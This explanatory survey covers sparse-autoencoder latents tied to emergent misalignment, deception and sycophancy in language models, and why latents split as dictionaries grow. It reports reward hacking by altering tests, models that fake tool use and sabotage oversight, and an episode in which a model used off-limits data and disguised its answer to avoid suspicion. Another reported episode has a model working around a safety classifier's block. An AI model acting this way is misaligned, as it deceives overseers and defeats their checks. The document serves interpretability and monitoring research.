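If latent #10 helps predict the training answers, it should also rise on the training data. A search could then use that data instead of prompts that already bring out the misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues repeated the first step of the search with 100 random examples from each of nine training sets, one of insecure code and eight of obviously wrong advice in different fields. The table compares the two rankings.

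| Latent | Rank on evaluation prompts | Rank on training data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm/satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing review | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Misc. fiction/narration | 401 | 573 |
| First person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

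The four latents that steer most strongly are all in the top 100. Someone reading the top texts for those 100 latents could notice one toxic character and several sarcastic ones, but the list also includes 96 other latents. Without an evaluation that brings out the misbehaviour, steering can't show which latents cause it. Wang and colleagues do not solve this problem.

### Where the latent and the score disagree

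Models fine-tuned on answers written by people are the main exception to the perfect separation. Wang and colleagues used vulnerable functions from public code, wrong solutions to math problems and poor question-and-answer pairs, along with harmless counterparts. After only 5 to 10 training steps, some of these models had moderate to high misalignment scores, yet latent #10 was not very active in them.

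Either the latent missed real misalignment or the misalignment score counted something else. Wang and colleagues favour the second explanation, with good reason. The harmful datasets produced only slightly more misalignment than the harmless ones, and not consistently. High misalignment scores came with high incoherence, and misalignment was under 1% when incoherence was below the usual limits. One model trained on ordinary Python functions advised a user to urinate on the lawn every morning to assert dominance over a neighbour, which is odd but far milder than advocating the enslavement of humanity. Training on four of the datasets produced less incoherence and less misalignment after GPT-4o minimally rewrote their answers, so part of the effect may come from training a model on text unlike its own. Wang and colleagues don't rule out true emergent misalignment from human-written data, and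 the latent's low activation can't settle the question because the latent may not be reliable here.

The opposite disagreement appeared in a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of reward hacking (cheating to get a high score). The training answers passed programming tests by altering the tests, skipping them or hard-coding the expected results. The model scored 0% for misalignment, but latent #10 was more active than in a control model trained on honest solutions, though less than in the broadly misaligned models. The model did behave worse in other tests, more often pretending to have used tools it didn't have, removing safety checks that slowed its work down, and inventing facts about events after its training data ended.

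The latent therefore correctly separated this model from the control, and the 44 questions were too narrow. But when Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with latent #10, the model sabotaged oversight more often and invented more facts, but did not become more deceptive about tools. So for deception about tools, a rise in the latent is at most a sign of some other problem.

It is hard to know how far these findings generalize, because the models are all copies of one model after brief fine-tuning, and most of the bad data is synthetic text that another model wrote on request. Wang and colleagues call this a relatively easy case for an audit. They already knew about the misbehaviour, a grader could detect it without much sampling, and the training was narrow enough for misalignment to be one of the largest internal changes. After months of varied training, many more latents would have changed,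 and an SAE trained on the base model might fit the resulting model less well.

### The suppressed assistant persona

Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens some latents. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examines the 1,000 latents in the same dictionary whose activation fell most. It numbers them from #-1 downwards and tests whether adding them back makes misaligned models behave well.

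The latent that fell most, #-1, also had the strongest effect. Restoring it brought both the misalignment score and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. The other latents that improved behaviour all increased incoherence. Of the ten best latents, five relate to giving explanations or advice and two to the answers in question-and-answer texts. The other three include one for sad news and one for formal documents.

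OpenAI calls latent #-1 the "assistant persona" latent. The web documents that activate it most are instructional texts with a tone like ChatGPT's. In chats, it is most active on the last token of the marker that opens every assistant message, and no other latent in the dictionary is as active there. It also responds slightly to "ChatGPT" in the system message and to "you" in the user message. Adding it makes answers clear, neutral and practical, while subtracting it makes them creative, abstract and whimsical. This is good evidence of a link with the assistant's role, but a latent for practical explanations by any speaker would show much of the same pattern.

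Many of the latents that best restore alignment cause little misalignment when subtracted from the original model, whereas steering with the toxic and sarcastic latents can either cause misalignment or reverse it. OpenAI therefore describes the toxic and sarcastic latents as drivers of misalignment and the assistant latents as protective. This difference makes sense if removing the helpful assistant persona doesn't determine which persona replaces it. A model that no longer writes like ChatGPT could write like a poet as easily as a villain, and the toxic latents would push it toward the villain.

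The success of restoring #-1 doesn't show that its fall caused the misalignment, because strong steering towards neutral, practical advice could displace villainous answers whatever their cause. OpenAI speculates that adopting any new persona involves suppressing the default one. Researchers could test this by training a model to play a harmless character, such as a pirate, and checking whether #-1 falls too.

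### The fine-tuning method matters

Wang and colleagues' loss experiment left open whether training uses the persona when it could learn the narrow task directly. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, found that in Qwen2.5-32B the answer depends on the training method. They compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with LoRA, a cheaper method that leaves each weight matrix *W* as it is and trains a small correction to it:

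$$W' = W + BA$$

*B* has only *r* columns and *A* only *r* rows, so the correction can act along at most *r* directions, where *r* is the rank. Drake and Eberstadt also used misaligned and aligned answers to compute a trait direction, which they call the persona direction. They then measured the cosine between this direction and the overall change in activations from fine-tuning. A positive cosine means that fine-tuning moved the model's activations towards the persona direction.

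| Training on insecure code | Misaligned answers | Cosine with persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

The LoRA figures come from single training runs, but the contrast with full fine-tuning held up when the researchers repeated the comparison with several random seeds. They suggest that a low-rank correction is too small to build a dedicated mechanism for writing insecure code, so training strengthens the existing persona instead, while full fine-tuning has room to learn the narrow skill by itself. Models at several checkpoints during full fine-tuning gave at most 0.75% misaligned answers, which is evidence against an early persona that later training suppressed. The negative cosine is weaker evidence, because full fine-tuning on secure code also moved the model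 away from the persona.

They checked the explanation with a version of the loss experiment. In the original model, the slope of the loss along the persona direction was −0.52 on insecure code, so a small step towards the persona lowered the loss. After full fine-tuning, the slope was about −0.004, and such a step no longer helped. But the original model's slope on secure code was −0.37, so much of the benefit did not depend on the code being insecure. In GPT-4o, by contrast, latent #10 raised the loss on nearly all correct advice.

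When the training prompts presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise, the LoRA-trained model gave misaligned answers 0.0% of the time instead of 4.75%, and movement along the persona direction nearly disappeared. This fits the idea that the persona helps the model predict bad code only when the prompt doesn't explain it.

Full fine-tuning isn't safe in general. On bad medical advice, it produced about 22% misaligned answers in the same model. On insecure code, it makes GPT-4o misaligned but left Qwen2.5-32B almost unaffected. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that some tasks lie closer to broad misalignment than others, that the distance differs between models, and that even full fine-tuning ends up in the misaligned region when the task is close. This is still a hypothesis, because they can't measure the distance in GPT-4o and their direct measure of it in Qwen is weak. The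 slope of the loss gives some support. Across four kinds of training data, its size after full fine-tuning put the misalignment rates in the right order, from 0.1% for code to 21.7% for medical advice, though four points would fall into that order by chance one time in 24.

To test whether the persona direction causes misalignment, researchers extracted it from one model and added it to the activations of another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave 2.83% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same size. This is an average over three training runs. They left out a fourth because its model had produced only one misaligned answer, too few to define a direction. The effect is small but appeared on all eight test questions. Removing the direction from the model trained on bad medical advice cut misalignment from 21% to 10%, while removing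 random directions made no difference. As with latent #10 in GPT-4o, removing one direction eliminates only part of the behaviour.

Subtracting the persona direction during training can increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice while subtracting this direction from its activations. Its misalignment rose from 24% to 50%, whereas subtracting random directions left it at 15 to 19%. They think training compensated for the subtraction by strengthening the persona further. The model can offset a constant subtraction by producing more of the same direction.

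Projecting out a direction deletes whatever component the activations have along it, however large. When Drake and Eberstadt did this during LoRA training on insecure code, 2.0% of coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they projected out a random direction, and the model still learned to write insecure code. Nadaf projected out a group of persona directions throughout the fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-14B and reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions changed nothing. He had found the persona directions before any fine-tuning, by having the model read identical answers after a system message that described the speaker as either reckless or careful. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But Nadaf's projection also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in its training data, which may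 partly explain why broad misalignment didn't appear.

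## Latents for deceptive and sycophantic behaviour

The latents that most strongly drive emergent misalignment in GPT-4o relate to toxicity and sarcasm, which a reader can usually spot in the answers. Lies and flattery are harder to spot, because a good lie reads like an honest statement. Many SAE dictionaries contain latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" or "insincerity or flattery", but these labels describe the text that activates the latents most, so the latents may not work as lie detectors. For example, a latent might activate on every news report about fraud but not when the model itself defrauds someone.

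### Text about lying and the act of lying

The cleanest way to separate the two is to compare a lie with an honest statement in the same words. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) did this with two specially trained models that both denied having a certain hidden goal, which only one of them had. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so the text didn't show which denial was the lie. A probe (a classifier trained on activations from labelled examples) still flagged 94% of the lies and only 3% of the honest denials. Its training data came from other conversations, so it couldn't simply have learned which model was which.

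A model's activations can therefore reveal a lie that its words don't, but this doesn't show that an SAE has a latent for lying. The probe was a small transformer that used activations from six layers, across all the tokens of the final exchange, and was trained on a collection of 163,016 labelled conversations. A latent is a single direction at one layer, and SAE training doesn't optimise it to detect lies.

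Early evidence for deception latents came from steering. In 2024 Anthropic studied the latents of its Claude 3 Sonnet model, in work now available as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026). One latent responds to passages about secrecy, such as black ops. When the researchers held it at five times its usual maximum, Claude planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user and keep a secret. So a latent identified from text about secrecy could also produce secretive behaviour. In another test, asking Claude to "forget" something reliably led to an untruthful answer. Among the latents active just before that answer, the researchers singled out one for internal conflicts and dilemmas rather than lying.

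### Labelled latents during strategic lies

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether deception latents are active when a model lies to win an adapted version of the party game Secret Hitler. The model reads a transcript of five finished rounds in which it is secretly the Fascist Leader, and the other players now ask directly which side it is on. It wins if they elect it, and nobody enforces the rule against lying. All 38 models lied at least once.

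In an SAE for Google's Gemma 2, four latents labelled as relating to deception, manipulation, political falsehoods and misinformation were inactive during most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy was reliably active. DeLeeuw and colleagues also steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 latents in a version of the game about snails and slugs. The model kept lying about its side whether they turned a deception latent fully down or fully up. The same method, applied to a banana latent, stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

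These failures are not conclusive, because most conditions had few trials and the prompt ordered the model to play ruthlessly. Suppressing three latents at once did occasionally prevent the lie, though it severely reduced coherence, and turning up a latent for people falling for trickery made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't. The model may also be able to lie in this game without a concept of deception, just by working out that "I am a Snail" is the winning answer.

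*Among Us* (2025) had more success with a different game, in which impostors hide among crewmates who try to expose them through discussion. The researchers first picked latents that distinguished quiz answers given under instructions to be honest from those given under instructions to be dishonest. They then measured how well each latent separated impostors from crewmates. These are five of the ten results:

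| Label of the latent | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud, or deceptive behavior | 0.675 |
| The assistant is being transparent about its limitations and uncertainties | 0.500 |
| Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

The last latent was usually more active for crewmates than for impostors. The researchers suggest that it responds to analysis of deception rather than to deception itself, which makes sense because crewmates spend the game trying to work out who is lying. A detector based on this latent would mostly flag honest players. Four of the ten latents scored exactly 0.500, the same score a latent would get if it never activated.

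The score of 0.851 is decent evidence that a labelled latent can track a model's own deception, but impostors and crewmates also have different instructions, so the latent may partly respond to the assigned role. Steering was again unsuccessful, because weak steering left the impostors' behaviour unchanged and strong steering made them hallucinate.

Comparing deceptive with honest text can also turn up latents that have little to do with lying. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, studied a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit flaws in a reward model and hide that it was doing so. The post used 3,573 pairs of ready-made answers, one hiding the goal and one admitting it, and reports 43 latents that were significantly more active on the answers that hid it. One responds to phrases like "As an AI language model" and another to praise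 for the user's question.

These are features of the wording. The praise latent also showed a difference, half as large, in the original Llama, which had no such goal to hide. A third latent showed a difference only in the trained model, which makes it a better candidate for a concealment latent, but the post doesn't describe what it responds to.

### Instructed and spontaneous lies

Combining many latents gives better results than relying on one. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) selected 1,598 latents whose labels contained words like "lie" or "deceit" and trained a classifier on their highest, lowest and average activations in each response. The classifier caught most lies with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but catching more than 99% of them raised that rate above 10%. Its success doesn't show that the labels are accurate, because it could give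 weight to any latent that happened to separate the training examples.

SAE latents do not seem to make lies easier to detect than raw activations do. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares the two in Gemma-2-27B, and the latents did about as well or slightly worse on most datasets. The main exception was lies told under pressure to give harmful answers, where latents improved some scores.

It also matters which lies researchers study, and they often study lies they instructed the model to tell. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), a few latents were active almost exclusively under either truthful or deceptive instructions. Those active under deceptive instructions may represent the instruction to lie, which is absent when a model lies without being told to.

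In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a probe separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies in an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% in a 70-billion-parameter one. The researchers don't consider this strong evidence that the probe is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle, but those are the lies a monitor most needs to catch.

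### Concealment in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has better examples of latents that are active during a model's own deception. In one episode, the answer the model had to work out was also stored in a database, in records that its instructions put off limits. The model came across the answer through an overly broad search, submitted it, and widened the confidence interval so that the result wouldn't look suspicious.

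No worrying latents were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests an honest mistake. Latents for cheating and having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. Latents for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active as the model chose the interval. But the model was also writing that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so these latents may have been responding to its written reasoning.

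Another episode avoids this problem. A safety classifier had blocked the model from putting a dangerous permissions flag in a script, and the model planned a way around the block. Secrecy latents were active although the text did not mention concealment. A second tool, which translates activations into words, indicated that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic therefore interprets the latents as tracking the circumvention itself rather than a belief that it was wrong.

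Anthropic also used such latents to search training transcripts on a large scale. It flagged a transcript if a latent's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and Anthropic discarded those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. The need to discard these transcripts is good evidence that the latents respond to text about a behaviour as well as to the behaviour itself.

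Steering with these latents can have the opposite of the expected effect. In one case, where the model was searching for credentials it wasn't supposed to have, subtracting a latent for unsafe and risky code made it stick to ordinary methods. Adding the latent also reduced the searching, because the model more often identified the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate steering increased the bad behaviour and stronger steering suppressed it. A test at only the two extremes, like the snail and slug experiments, could miss this pattern.

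Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the model's activations represent the situation it is in, for example "agent managing a known violation in a monitored environment". The model would then conceal things because that is what usually follows in such situations. If so, the concealment latents could still serve as a warning, but they would track the situation rather than a deceitful character or the act of lying. Peiris offers this mainly as an alternative to explaining the behaviour by emotions, and proposes checking whether Anthropic's emotion vectors stay flat while the concealment latents are active. Even if they did, that would not show whether the latents represent a situation, a character or an act.

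### Sycophancy-labelled latents

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured one form of it, in which a model abandons its own answer for one that the user or a professor suggests. Models usually did this less when they wrote out their reasoning first. When a professor suggested a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B gave up a correct one 84% of the time if it answered directly, but 21% of the time if it reasoned first.

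To study the reasoning itself, Feng and colleagues searched a public database of latents for the word "sycophantic" and selected the closest matches for Qwen, Gemma and Llama. They divided each piece of reasoning into 100 segments and tracked the latents' activation across them. When the reasoning corrected a sycophantic answer, the latents were typically active early, and their activation fell sharply within the first half. When the model ended up agreeing with the suggestion, they stayed active for much longer, and their activation sometimes rose towards the end. This broadly matches what the researchers found by decoding the model's preferred answer from its intermediate layers.

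The evidence for sycophancy latents is weak because many of the latents have labels unrelated to sycophancy. A few of Qwen's have relevant labels, such as "people pleasing" and "insincerity or flattery", but Llama's include "Democratic", "presidential" and "fans". Feng and colleagues also rescaled each latent's activations separately, so the curves show when a latent was most active, but not whether it was more active in sycophantic answers than in corrected ones. They accurately describe the analysis as illustrative.

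Steering provides somewhat better evidence. Wang, Wu and colleagues computed a trait direction for sycophancy in Llama-3-8B from 50 pairs of answers (*Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, 2025). 108 latents were more active on the sycophantic answers, but a language model judged only eight of them relevant from their labels. The researchers subtracted the directions of the other 100 from the trait direction and added those of 12 more latents with suitable labels.

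The refined direction produced sycophantic answers to 17 of 50 test questions (34%), compared with 10 (20%) for the original direction and 1 (2%) without steering. The difference of seven answers between the two directions could be due to chance, but similar improvements on four other behaviours suggest that the labels carry some information about what the latents do. The refined direction combined 20 latents, so no single sycophancy latent was responsible.

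### Latent attribution

All of these searches start from what a latent responds to, whereas latent attribution starts from how much the latent contributes to an answer. Dupré la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, developed it at OpenAI as an alternative to model diffing. It needs only prompts on which one model sometimes behaves badly and sometimes well, not a well-behaved earlier version of the model.

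Suppose a model gives a bad completion *C* to a prompt. At prompt token *t*, its activation $a_t$ has a component $a_t \cdot d_i$ along the decoder direction of latent *i*. One could replace this component with its average over many prompts, $\bar a \cdot d_i$, and measure how much the log-loss *L* on *C* changes. If $d_i$ has length 1, the change is

$$\Delta L_{i,t} = L\big(a_t - c\,d_i\big) - L(a_t), \qquad c = (a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i$$

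If the loss rises, the direction was making the bad completion more likely. But this takes a separate run of the model for every latent, which is too expensive for about two million of them. Dupré la Tour and Mossing instead compute the gradient $g_t = \nabla_{a_t} L$, which gives the slope of the loss in every direction at once, and use a first-order approximation:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

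A direction scores highly if moving along it would lower the loss on *C* and the activation is already well above average along it. The approximation is poor when the slope changes a lot between the actual and average values.

Many latents help produce any answer, good or bad. To cancel these out, the researchers sample a good completion to the same prompt, calculate its attribution the same way, and subtract it. They average the difference over the prompt's tokens and many pairs of completions, then steer with the 100 highest-ranking latents to check their effects.

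In a made-up example, the activation is 3 units above average along a latent's direction. The slope is −0.2 for the bad completion and +0.1 for the good one, so the attributions are 0.6 and −0.3, and the difference is 0.9. A latent for the topic of the prompt might have a slope of −0.2 for both completions, so its difference would be 0.

Both completions follow the same prompt, so the activations on its tokens are the same and only the slopes differ. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the latent is more active before a bad answer than before a good one. Such a latent may be useful for steering but poor at predicting bad answers. The formula also leaves out the encoder, so a latent can get a high score even when the SAE would have set its activation to zero.

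Dupré la Tour and Mossing first tried the method on a model with emergent misalignment from inaccurate health advice, using 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions. The tokens closest to the top latents included *outrage*, *murdering*, *fraudulent* and *satan*. The second case study used 148 pairs and a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. In both cases, they compared the method's top 100 latents with the 100 whose activation differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. More of the method's latents could steer models towards or away from the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

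### The "provocative" latent

The same latent ranked first in both case studies. Steering with it also had the strongest effect, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. These are presumably percentage points, at least for misalignment, since the model showed no misalignment before steering.

Dupré la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent. The tokens closest to its decoder direction include *outrage*, *screaming*, *unacceptable* and *evil*. It activates most strongly on long political arguments, often emotionally charged, and steering with it makes answers aggressive and incendiary. In the narrower sense of "persona", it looks more like a latent for tone than for character, because people of any character can rant about politics.

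This fits poorly with the idea that each kind of bad behaviour comes from its own character with its own latent. On that view, we would expect misalignment to come from a villain and undesirable validation from a flatterer, but screaming is unusual for a flatterer. Instead, the model may be abandoning the measured tone of its usual assistant persona in both cases. An emphatic answer to a user with a strong opinion could easily turn into emphatic agreement. A useful test would be to restore the assistant latent, #-1, which makes answers neutral and practical, in the model that validates too much.

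The two characters could still be separate, each a combination of several latents that includes the provocative one. Dupré la Tour and Mossing don't report how many of the other 99 latents the two lists share, which would help settle this. The two gradings may also overlap, since an answer that eagerly endorses a user's plan for revenge is both malicious and too validating. Or this dictionary may have only one latent for heated language, where a larger dictionary would have separate latents for abuse and enthusiastic agreement.

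## Why latents split as dictionaries grow

A larger dictionary often has several latents where a smaller one has a single latent. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. A larger SAE had three latents in its place: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes plain text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues use this example to ask whether any dictionary size gives the "right" list of features.

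### Splitting, absorption and composition

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent for punctuation marks that splits into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. The decoder direction of each narrow latent includes whatever the marks have in common, so the information is kept, but no single latent detects punctuation in general any longer.

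In feature absorption, the broad latent remains but does not activate on cases that a more specific latent covers. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent activated on female words such as "she" and "girl" and on names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, its counterpart no longer activated on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. Absorption is easy to miss because the texts that activate the broad latent most strongly still fit its label.

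In feature composition, one latent represents a combination of features that can vary independently, such as "blue square", when "blue" and "square" could have had separate latents. Splitting instead divides one property into kinds, but the results can look alike. If a larger dictionary has latents for blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles, the old "blue" latent seems to have split by shape, and the old "square" latent seems to have split by colour. Judging by its label, GPT-4o's "sarcasm in fiction" latent could be such a combination.

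### Why sparsity favours narrow latents

Suppose every passage in a set of stories has one of three characters (a pirate, a nurse or a judge) in one of four settings (a ship, a hospital, a court or a market). An SAE can represent these with 3 + 4 = 7 latents, two active at a time, or with 3 × 4 = 12 combined latents, one active at a time.

Suppose each character and setting has its own direction of length 1, all perpendicular, so that the activation for a pirate on a ship is the sum of two directions. Two separate latents reconstruct it perfectly with an activation of 1 each, and the older sparsity penalty is then 2λ. A combined latent with a decoder direction of length 1 also reconstructs it perfectly, but with a single activation of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ. TopK has no such penalty, but the combined latent takes up one of the *k* places instead of two, so the SAE can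 use the free place to reduce its error elsewhere.

A dictionary of seven latents is too small to give each of the twelve combinations its own latent. With twelve latents, an SAE could represent each combination separately, or it could keep the original seven and use the other five for new features. Which option lowers the loss more depends on how common the new features are. An SAE tends to learn common features first, so the features still missing from a large dictionary are mostly rare, and splitting a common feature can lower the loss more than adding a rare one.

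The penalty also favours absorption, as a proof that Shi and colleagues present makes clear. Let $w_1$ be the direction for female words and $w_2$ a perpendicular direction for "Lily", both of length 1. "Lily" never occurs without the broader feature, so its activation is $w_1 + w_2$. Now consider a family of two-latent dictionaries with a dial δ that runs from 0 to 1:

| Latent | Encoder vector | Decoder direction | Activation on "Lily" |
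|---|---|---|---|
| Female words | $w_1 - \delta w_2$ | $w_1$ | $1 - \delta$ |
| "Lily" | $w_2$ | $w_2 + \delta w_1$ | 1 |

The reconstruction is exact at every setting of the dial:

$$(1-\delta)\,w_1 + (w_2 + \delta w_1) = w_1 + w_2$$

At δ = 0, each latent matches its feature. At δ = 1, the broad latent does not activate on "Lily", and the penalty on that token has fallen from 2λ to λ. If decoder directions must have length 1, the penalty still falls steadily, but only to 1.41λ. The proof covers only this family of dictionaries, so it shows that moving towards absorption lowers the loss, but not that training must end there.

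### When a combined latent is worth its cost

If fewer active latents were always better, the best dictionary would have one latent for every possible text. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a different standard. They treat the SAE as a code for sending activations to someone else, and prefer the code with the shortest messages. For each token, the sender has to transmit which latents are active and how strongly, which takes at most about

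$$DL \approx L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. Here $L_0$ is the number of active latents, *D* is the dictionary size and *B* is the number of bits for each activation. Fewer active latents shorten the message, but a larger dictionary makes it more expensive to specify each one.

For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and *B* = 7, the message is 1,405 bits long. Sending the 768 raw numbers at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one latent for each possible 128-token text would have only one active latent, but its message would be longer than the SAE's. The formula gives about 2,006 bits, nearly all of them to specify which latent is active. Ayonrinde and colleagues print 13,993 for this case, apparently because they multiplied *B* by $\log_2 D$ instead of adding it.

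They then consider two features, A and B, that are either present or absent. An SAE can have one latent for each, or three latents for "A without B", "B without A" and "both". The length of the message is the sum of the latents' entropies, where a latent that is active with probability *p* contributes

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here are two made-up cases in which each feature is present on 10% of tokens:

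| A and B occur together on | Two latents: average active | Two latents: bits | Three latents: average active | Three latents: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (independent) | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 8% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.12 | 0.685 |

The three-latent version always has fewer active latents, so a sparsity penalty favours it in both cases. But it gives a shorter message only when the features usually occur together, so judged by message length, a combination is worth its own latent when it is common enough.

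But the standard sometimes favors combined features over separate ones. For the characters and settings, with *B* = 7, the formula gives 19.6 bits for the seven separate latents and 10.6 for the twelve combined ones, because each passage has exactly one character and one setting, so the combined code sends one number instead of two. The formula also leaves out the bits needed to send the decoder once, which increase with the size of the dictionary. And the shortest code isn't necessarily the one the model uses.

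### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to find out what the extra latents in a larger SAE do. They insert a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. The latent is novel if the error falls, because it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and a reconstruction latent if the error rises, because the stitched SAE now represents the same thing twice. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768.

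Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues counted a latent as novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 (43%) were novel relative to the smallest. One activates on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its squared error by almost 10%. When they compared two SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a match, so a different random start explains little of the 43%.

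A larger dictionary therefore contains both new features and new versions of old ones. Swapping in the new versions, called reconstruction latents, almost always reduced the number of active latents, as expected if sparsity causes them to form. Some reconstruction latents were similar to several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggests that they are combinations of those latents.

The exact shares are less reliable than the general result because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the cosines form a continuous range that the cut-off divides at a chosen point. Gemma needed a different cut-off, 0.4. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) addresses the separate problem of how to decide whether two latents match.

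Leask and colleagues also looked for composition directly by training a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. They trained it on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE, with a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

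This is good evidence that large dictionaries contain directions with interpretable parts, but weaker evidence that the latents are merely combinations of those parts, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Some of the remaining variance could be specific to Einstein. Unlike a blue square, Einstein also has properties a model has to represent that don't follow from his being a famous German scientist. The meta-SAE analyses only decoder weights, so it doesn't show whether GPT-2 uses one feature for Einstein or combines several.

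### How common absorption is

The standard measurement of absorption uses spelling, because the correct answer is known for every word. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that track the first letter of a word and compared them with probes trained for the same task. No SAE matched the probes. Shi and colleagues describe the clearest case, a latent in Gemma 2 2B for words beginning with S. It is fairly accurate overall but doesn't activate on the word "short", where a latent specific to that word activates instead. Switching off the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter by more than 6 logits (the model's raw scores for its next token), while switching off any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Removing the probe's S direction from the "short" latent eliminated the effect, so the narrow latent had taken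 over both the broad latent's information and its causal role.

Across their dictionaries, the average absorption rate reached about 0.35 and rose with both width and sparsity. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found the same trend over all 26 letters, but it also found latents that missed words without absorption. In ReLU SAEs with fewer than about 50 active latents, the latents for a letter were active on only 9 to 70% of its words, and no other latent had absorbed the rest. A latent can therefore miss cases because the SAE never learned the whole feature.

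The rates depend on three thresholds that Chanin and colleagues set by hand, and they come from a single kind of task. Every word has one first letter, and words are the kind of specific item that gets its own latent, so there is little reason to expect an arbitrary broad feature to lose a third of its cases. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size, because the proof above doesn't depend on spelling.

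Small dictionaries have the opposite problem. Shi and colleagues describe hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents merges correlated features into one. So when a larger SAE splits a broad latent, it may be breaking up a real feature or correctly separating a mixture.

### Finer structure or a product of training

Some splitting certainly comes from the training objective. Shi and colleagues report a demonstration by Makelov and colleagues that used data drawn from two clusters in 100 dimensions, with no finer structure to find. For almost every penalty weight they tried, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents still achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary of two.

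*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a general version of this result. In an optimal dictionary with the λ penalty, a latent can't be active only when another one is, unless their directions coincide. A latent for all dogs therefore can't coexist with a latent for labradors. The dictionary can replace the "dog" latent with one latent per breed, which is splitting, or turn it into "dogs other than labradors", which is absorption. With enough latents, this continues until each direction in which data lie has its own latent. If this is right, a large SAE can lack a broad latent without this being evidence that the model lacks the broad feature.

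Dorrell checked a real GPT-2 SAE and found no forbidden pairs among 3,700 latents on text like its training data. Forbidden pairs did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on code. The division of labour between latents thus seems to fit the training text and can fail on other kinds of text.

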